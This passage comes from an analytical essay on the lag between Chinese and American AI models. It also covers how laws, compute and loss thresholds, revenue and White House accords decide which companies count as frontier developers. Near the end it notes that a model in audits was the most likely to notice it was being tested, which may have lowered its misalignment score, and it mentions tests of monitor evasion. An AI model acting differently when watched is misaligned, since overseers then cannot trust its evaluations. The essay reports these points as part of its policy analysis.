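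That choice may also explain much of the apparent improvement from V4 Pro's eight months to GLM-5.2's six. CAISI tested V4 Pro in five equally weighted fields, including abstract reasoning, one of the model's weakest. The GLM-5.2 assessment left that field out. CAISI published both models' scores on eight tests. They were within about 2 percentage points of each other on seven, and GLM-5.2 led by 7 points on the eighth, the hacking challenges. Models this similar should not differ by four months of American progress, the time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

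The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda. It points out that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index stayed fairly constant. The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI is part of the US government. But CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 is four months behind in cybersecurity matches the British institute's result on short tasks, and its estimates of overall lag are close to Epoch's average for Chinese models.

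Kimi K3 shows how much the estimated lag can depend on the choice of tasks. In July it ranked first on Arena's web development board, so it had no lag there. On the Artificial Analysis index, which then gave 58% of its weight to coding and agent tasks, scaling01 puts it about 1.5 months behind. The ECI estimate was about five months, partly because the ECI also includes difficult mathematics, on which Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. That estimate was preliminary, and the 90% interval for the score, 154 to 158 points, was wide enough to change which OpenAI model counts as the match.

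Kimi K3 was further behind in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The two institutes did not convert this gap into months. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from a single test of 41 tasks, so any estimate in months would have been very uncertain.

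Later estimates for open-weight models are at the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months in cybersecurity, and a September estimate of a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Given these estimates and CAISI's results, six or seven months is a better summary of the lag on demanding work than the four-month average.

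### Models outside the public rankings

All these lags depend on when the leaders release their models. Epoch warns that its estimates may be too short because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Its table includes an AI mathematician from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026, that is marked unreleased and has no score.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much release policy can matter. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave selected organizations access on 7 April, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which is probably a smaller model trained from Mythos and has almost the same ECI. The public therefore waited three and a half months for a capability Anthropic already had, about as long as some of the published lags.

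If scaling01's trend line holds, a Chinese model will reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 in early March 2027. That would be nine months after Fable 5's public release, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release, and more than 12 months after the first known use inside Anthropic. The 90% range for the trend runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

This is a forward-looking lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The published lags instead measure the time since the leader was at the follower's level, so the size of the leader's latest jump doesn't affect them. On a test of building software exploits, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 38%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%. GLM-5.2's four-month lag in cybersecurity would have been the same even if Mythos Preview had scored 90%. UK AISI cautions that its estimated lag of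 four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

CAISI ran the American models in these tests with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers use the models with those safeguards on, so the leading models may be less useful to them for such tasks than the scores suggest.

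Followers also finish models before they release them. The real lag between two companies is the lag between their releases, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month, but nobody has published both sides' delays, so the size of the correction is unknown.

### Whether followers can take the lead

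Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. The developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on answers from the leaders' models (distillation). Only its own inventions could put it ahead, but copying and distillation help it catch up, so it needs a smaller breakthrough to overtake.

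A lag of several months is about what we would expect from a competent company that copies the leader's methods. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even if a follower understood a new method at once, it might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving.

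Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can save a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. About 4 billion tokens can be enough for such training, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation multiplies a follower's effective computing power several times, but less than tenfold. A follower still has to run its own trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning on a wide range of tasks.

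Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped in practice. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and scale. scaling01 thinks distillation contributed something but admits that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much.

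Withholding the best models should slow followers down if they depend on answers from the leaders' models, but much less if they depend mainly on their own engineering. Either way, withholding a model makes the public gap look smaller, because followers are compared with a weaker model. scaling01 believes this is mostly why Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

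A near-frontier developer can briefly lead on one kind of task, as Moonshot did in web development. Keeping a general lead is harder. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, because other companies had released new models. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on that index in late 2027 but never on the ECI, so the forecast, like the lag, depends on the measure. Interconnects expects open models to stay close in coding but remain in "perpetual catch-up" elsewhere, as closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

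Epoch considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Google and Meta also have plenty of computing power, and both returned to the top of a leaderboard in 2026 within months of looking well behind. A six-month lag is therefore much easier to reverse for a company like Google than for one like Z.ai. The leaders can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Epoch expects this advantage to grow over the next few years, which could lengthen the lag even if the difference in computing power stays the same.

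## What market shares, laws and membership lists count instead

Governments and businesses often need to know which AI companies matter most. To find out, they may look at users and revenue, how much computation went into a model, or who has signed an agreement, but few use Arena. OpenAI had no model in the top ten of Arena's text board in late November 2026, but any list based on customers would have to include it.

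### Why a high rank doesn't bring the customers

An Arena vote costs nothing, and the voter doesn't know which companies made the two models. A customer knows the company and the price, and has probably used one of the products before. Businesses also care about reliability and what happens to their data. Sometimes users hardly choose at all, because an employer has signed a contract or a phone comes with an assistant built in.

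Economists often describe such choices with a formula of the same shape as Arena's. The share of customers who choose developer i is

$$s_i = \frac{e^{\,q_i - \beta p_i + h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q_j - \beta p_j + h_j}}$$

q is the quality of the developer's model, p is its price, β is how strongly customers react to price, and h is everything else that attracts them, such as habit or a contract. When two developers have the same p and h, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and a 25-point lead in quality gives the leader 53.6% of customers. If h is worth 200 points more for the follower than for the leader, the leader's share falls to 27%.

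The formula can also understate the effect of quality. Arena's voters judge one pair of answers at a time, while a company usually picks one model for thousands of tasks. If every buyer knew which model was better on average, and nothing else mattered, they would all buy it, even if it led by a single point.

Habit slows changes in market share. Suppose a developer has 20% of a two-company market and releases a model rated 50 points higher than its rival's, but only a tenth of customers reconsider their choice each year. The developer keeps 18 percentage points of its old share and wins 57% of the customers who reconsider, so after a year it has just under 24% of the market.

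Price can matter more than any of this. At October's costs per task, a business running 10,000 tasks a month like those in the Artificial Analysis index would pay about $91,000 more a month for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting than for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, although both models scored in the top ten. A new model usually comes with a new price and publicity, so sales figures alone can't show how many customers chose it because of its rank.

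### Users and revenue

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), OpenAI faced questions in early December about a count that put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion. Such a count depends on whether it covers a week or a month, and whether it counts people or accounts. Even at half that figure, ChatGPT would have about 60 times as many users as Arena had in June.

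Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users, but AI companies usually publicize it as a run rate, often a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's was close to $70 billion in late September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Anthropic's was about $80 billion in early December, a figure implied by The Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky*, which describes a forecast of $1.2 trillion for the end of 2027 as a 15-fold increase. The forecaster runs a fund with a large stake in Anthropic and is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. These ties are a good reason to doubt the forecast, and some reason to want audited accounts for the present figure too.

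| Developer | Place on Arena's text board, late November | Artificial Analysis index, late November | Annual revenue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3rd | 1st | About $80 billion (December) |
| OpenAI | No model in the top ten | 2nd | Almost $70 billion (September) |
| Google | 1st | 3rd | Mostly advertising, so not comparable |
| Meta | 2nd | At least 14 points behind Google | Mostly advertising, so not comparable |

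The two revenue figures are more than two months apart, and OpenAI's revenue may have grown in between, although Radar Digital has described it as stagnant. The two companies may also account for sales through cloud providers differently. If Anthropic is ahead, it is ahead despite a much smaller consumer business, probably because most chatbot users pay nothing.

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in revenue and on both rankings, so their order can't show which ranking revenue follows more closely. But OpenAI's revenue fits its second place on the index better than its absence from the text board's top ten. That makes sense if businesses pay mainly for programming and office work, which the index tests, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

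Another common measure is developer traffic, which analysts often take from gateways, services that pass a programmer's requests on to many companies' models. Gateway users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably react faster than other customers to a new model or a price cut. The figures exclude large businesses that buy directly from a developer. They also exclude people who run open-weight models on their own machines, so both traffic and revenue understate the use of open models, many of which are Chinese.

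The stock market isn't much help either. The Business Times notes that Anthropic's shares fell after a researcher there used Claude in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Who is a frontier developer in law

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, or has begun training one that it intends to take past that number. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards.

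New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. The European Union's AI Act instead classifies models, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for a "large" frontier developer |
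| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for a "large" frontier developer |
| EU, AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) | None |

The revenue test makes no difference for the leading companies, since $500 million is less than 1% of OpenAI's or Anthropic's annualized revenue. It matters for start-ups, because California requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model, but requires only large ones to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. A start-up whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would therefore not count as large until 2028, while a small laboratory inside a giant company would count from the start.

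Under the European law, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. One criterion for designation is reach, which the law presumes to be high if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is the only one of the three laws under which a model's number of customers matters.

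These definitions can produce a very different list from Arena's. SB 53 covers a model from the start of training, so a company can be a frontier developer because of a model no outsider has seen, while Arena ranks only models the public can use. A company also keeps its status under SB 53 after rivals overtake it. xAI dropped out of the 25-point count on text between March and November, but that would not change its status under the law.

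None of the laws exempts Chinese companies. The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. ByteDance and Alibaba easily pass California's revenue test, so their status there depends on how much computation they have used and whether the state can enforce its law against them. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 led Arena's web development board in July, would fall outside the definition altogether if it had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

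Developers mostly keep their training computation secret, so outsiders can't easily work out which ones the law covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to carry out SB 53, says that which companies to cover is one of the choices California has to make early on. According to the report, those choices are likely to matter elsewhere too, because SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

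### Frontier models below the threshold

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure therefore seems to cover much the same computation as SB 53 does.

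This doesn't take Anthropic off California's list, because one model above the threshold is enough. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably exceeded 10^26. But the duty to publish a report before release applies to each frontier model separately, so most of the year's Claude models may have been exempt, even though some were among the best in the world.

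Outsiders had generally guessed too high. A standard approximation for training computation is

$$C \approx 6 N D$$

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Nesov had previously assumed about 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter for the Opus 4 models, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov changed the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Both sets of assumptions had seemed reasonable, and they put the same models on opposite sides of the legal line. Forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold, such as Epoch AI's projection of ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, may be too high for the same reason.

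机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capability. As AI makes research more productive, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Such a company might never qualify as a frontier developer under SB 53, even if it led the world.

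A fixed threshold could lose its meaning within a few years as methods improve. Nesov guesses that the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then get about three times as much out of each operation. A model as good as Fable 5 would then take about 10^26, which is the American threshold. If methods kept improving threefold each year, a little over two years later a company could match Fable 5 with a tenth as many operations and fall below the European threshold too. The threefold yearly rate is only an illustration, but it suggests that lowering a threshold tenfold would delay the problem rather than solve it.

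Anthropic favors lowering the compute threshold anyway. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish said the company had supported 10^26 FLOPs in SB 53 as a starting point and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Its efficiency advantage is hard to check while competitors publish nothing comparable.

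A high threshold still covers the largest projects. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next frontier model will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the American threshold. Companies with plenty of computing power tend to use better methods to build stronger models, not just to build the same ones with less of it. A compute threshold may therefore keep identifying the companies that set records with very large runs, while missing those that match or beat them with smaller ones.

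Kaplan also cautions that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and the production of training data need so much of it. The total for one training run includes very little of this computation. The AI Act's recitals count computation used to generate artificial training data, while SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that in November an expert panel appointed by California's governor recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would be a better guide to who might lead next year than the size of any one training run.

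### Measuring capability instead of computation

Kaplan was answering a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants companies to agree on limits based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. In its usual form, the loss over N tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

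where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave high probabilities to the right tokens has a low loss. Both companies want such limits for "pacing", which means holding back stronger models until people are better able to understand and monitor them. But any measure good enough for that purpose could also define a frontier developer.

Loss has advantages over computation. It falls when methods improve, even if the amount of computation stays the same. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a much better guide than computation alone. Loss also doesn't saturate as easily as an ordinary test, and a company can measure it before the riskier stages of training begin.

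Loss has a basic flaw as a way to count companies, though. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761, but the two companies measured them on different text, so the figures can't be compared. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways. The companies would first have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from a comparison with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

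| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places but differ by 10 points in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable o3. METR also found that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as before, while the rise in capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much.

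The other objections concern incentives. No customer buys a model for its pretraining loss, so a company could let the loss get worse with almost no harm to its business, for instance by changing how training ends. To score worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the product. A limit on loss could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks would be more dangerous. In Anthropic's audits, four recent models showed less misaligned behavior the larger they were, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score.

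Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: a capability index such as the ECI, applied after training is complete; tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and a record of how far AI is speeding up AI research and how much humans still take part in it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release.

A threshold on a capability index would fix the main problem with compute thresholds, since a company couldn't stay below it by training more efficiently. It would also avoid much of Lewis's objection to such indices, which mainly concerns the distances between models. But a law would have to define the index precisely. Epoch's version and Anthropic's both put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, yet Claude Fable 5 scores 161 on Epoch's and about 170 on Anthropic's. Epoch also recalculates old scores whenever it adds new tests, so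 a model near the threshold could cross it without changing.

The choice of threshold would matter as much as the 25-point rule does on Arena. On AECI, Fable 5.2 scores 179 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176, so a threshold of 175 would include both Anthropic and OpenAI. At 180, neither company's released models would qualify, but two of Anthropic's unreleased models would (182 and 186). OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, but 机器之心 gives no AECI score for it. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their publicly available form, so the comparison probably favors Claude somewhat.

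### Membership lists

Governments also single out companies by inviting them to sign agreements. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI): Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They promised internal controls on their frontier models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit reports that it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors.

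Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the signers as the leaders of "every major American lab", in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The scores mostly support his description. Every developer within 25 points of the top of Arena's text board in late November had signed, and so had the top three on the Artificial Analysis index. But the list includes Nvidia, mainly because the others need its chips, and omits Microsoft, whose image model was second only to OpenAI's on Arena that month.

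Earlier lists were longer. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) names fifteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that year. The first seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and only four of them signed the 2026 accord. The next eight included Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which are better known for business software than for frontier models. The 2023 commitments also covered matters such as labeling AI-generated content, which concern many companies that don't build frontier models, so the drop from fifteen companies to six doesn't mean that the number of frontier developers fell by that much.

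| List | Companies | What it mostly selects for | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 | Prominent American AI and software companies | xAI, all Chinese developers |
| AI Elections Accord | 27 | Companies that could make, spread or detect fake election content | Most Chinese developers, Mistral |
| Data center power pledge, 2026 | 7 | Large users of electricity | Anthropic, all Chinese developers |
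| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Leading American developers, and Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the power pledge, promising to cover the energy costs of their data centers, according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. These signers differ from the AI leaders, since Anthropic, which leads the Artificial Analysis index, is missing, and Oracle is there because it builds data centers. The signers of the elections accord, listed in the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, include TikTok and the antivirus company McAfee. ByteDance founded TikTok, but TikTok's role in elections is as a video-sharing platform.

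Chinese developers are missing from the White House lists because the White House did not invite them, regardless of what their models can do. Other hosts have invited them. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A count of frontier developers based only on the 2026 accord would miss Moonshot and Alibaba, which were both within 25 points of the top in web development five weeks before the signing.

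Whether absent developers weaken an agreement depends on how much they rely on the companies inside it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without learning from American models and methods. If that is right, American companies that held back their models would also slow Chinese developers, and the United States could regulate a handful of its own companies without losing its lead. ChinaTalk also argues that revenue the American companies gave up wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers copy, which is still disputed.
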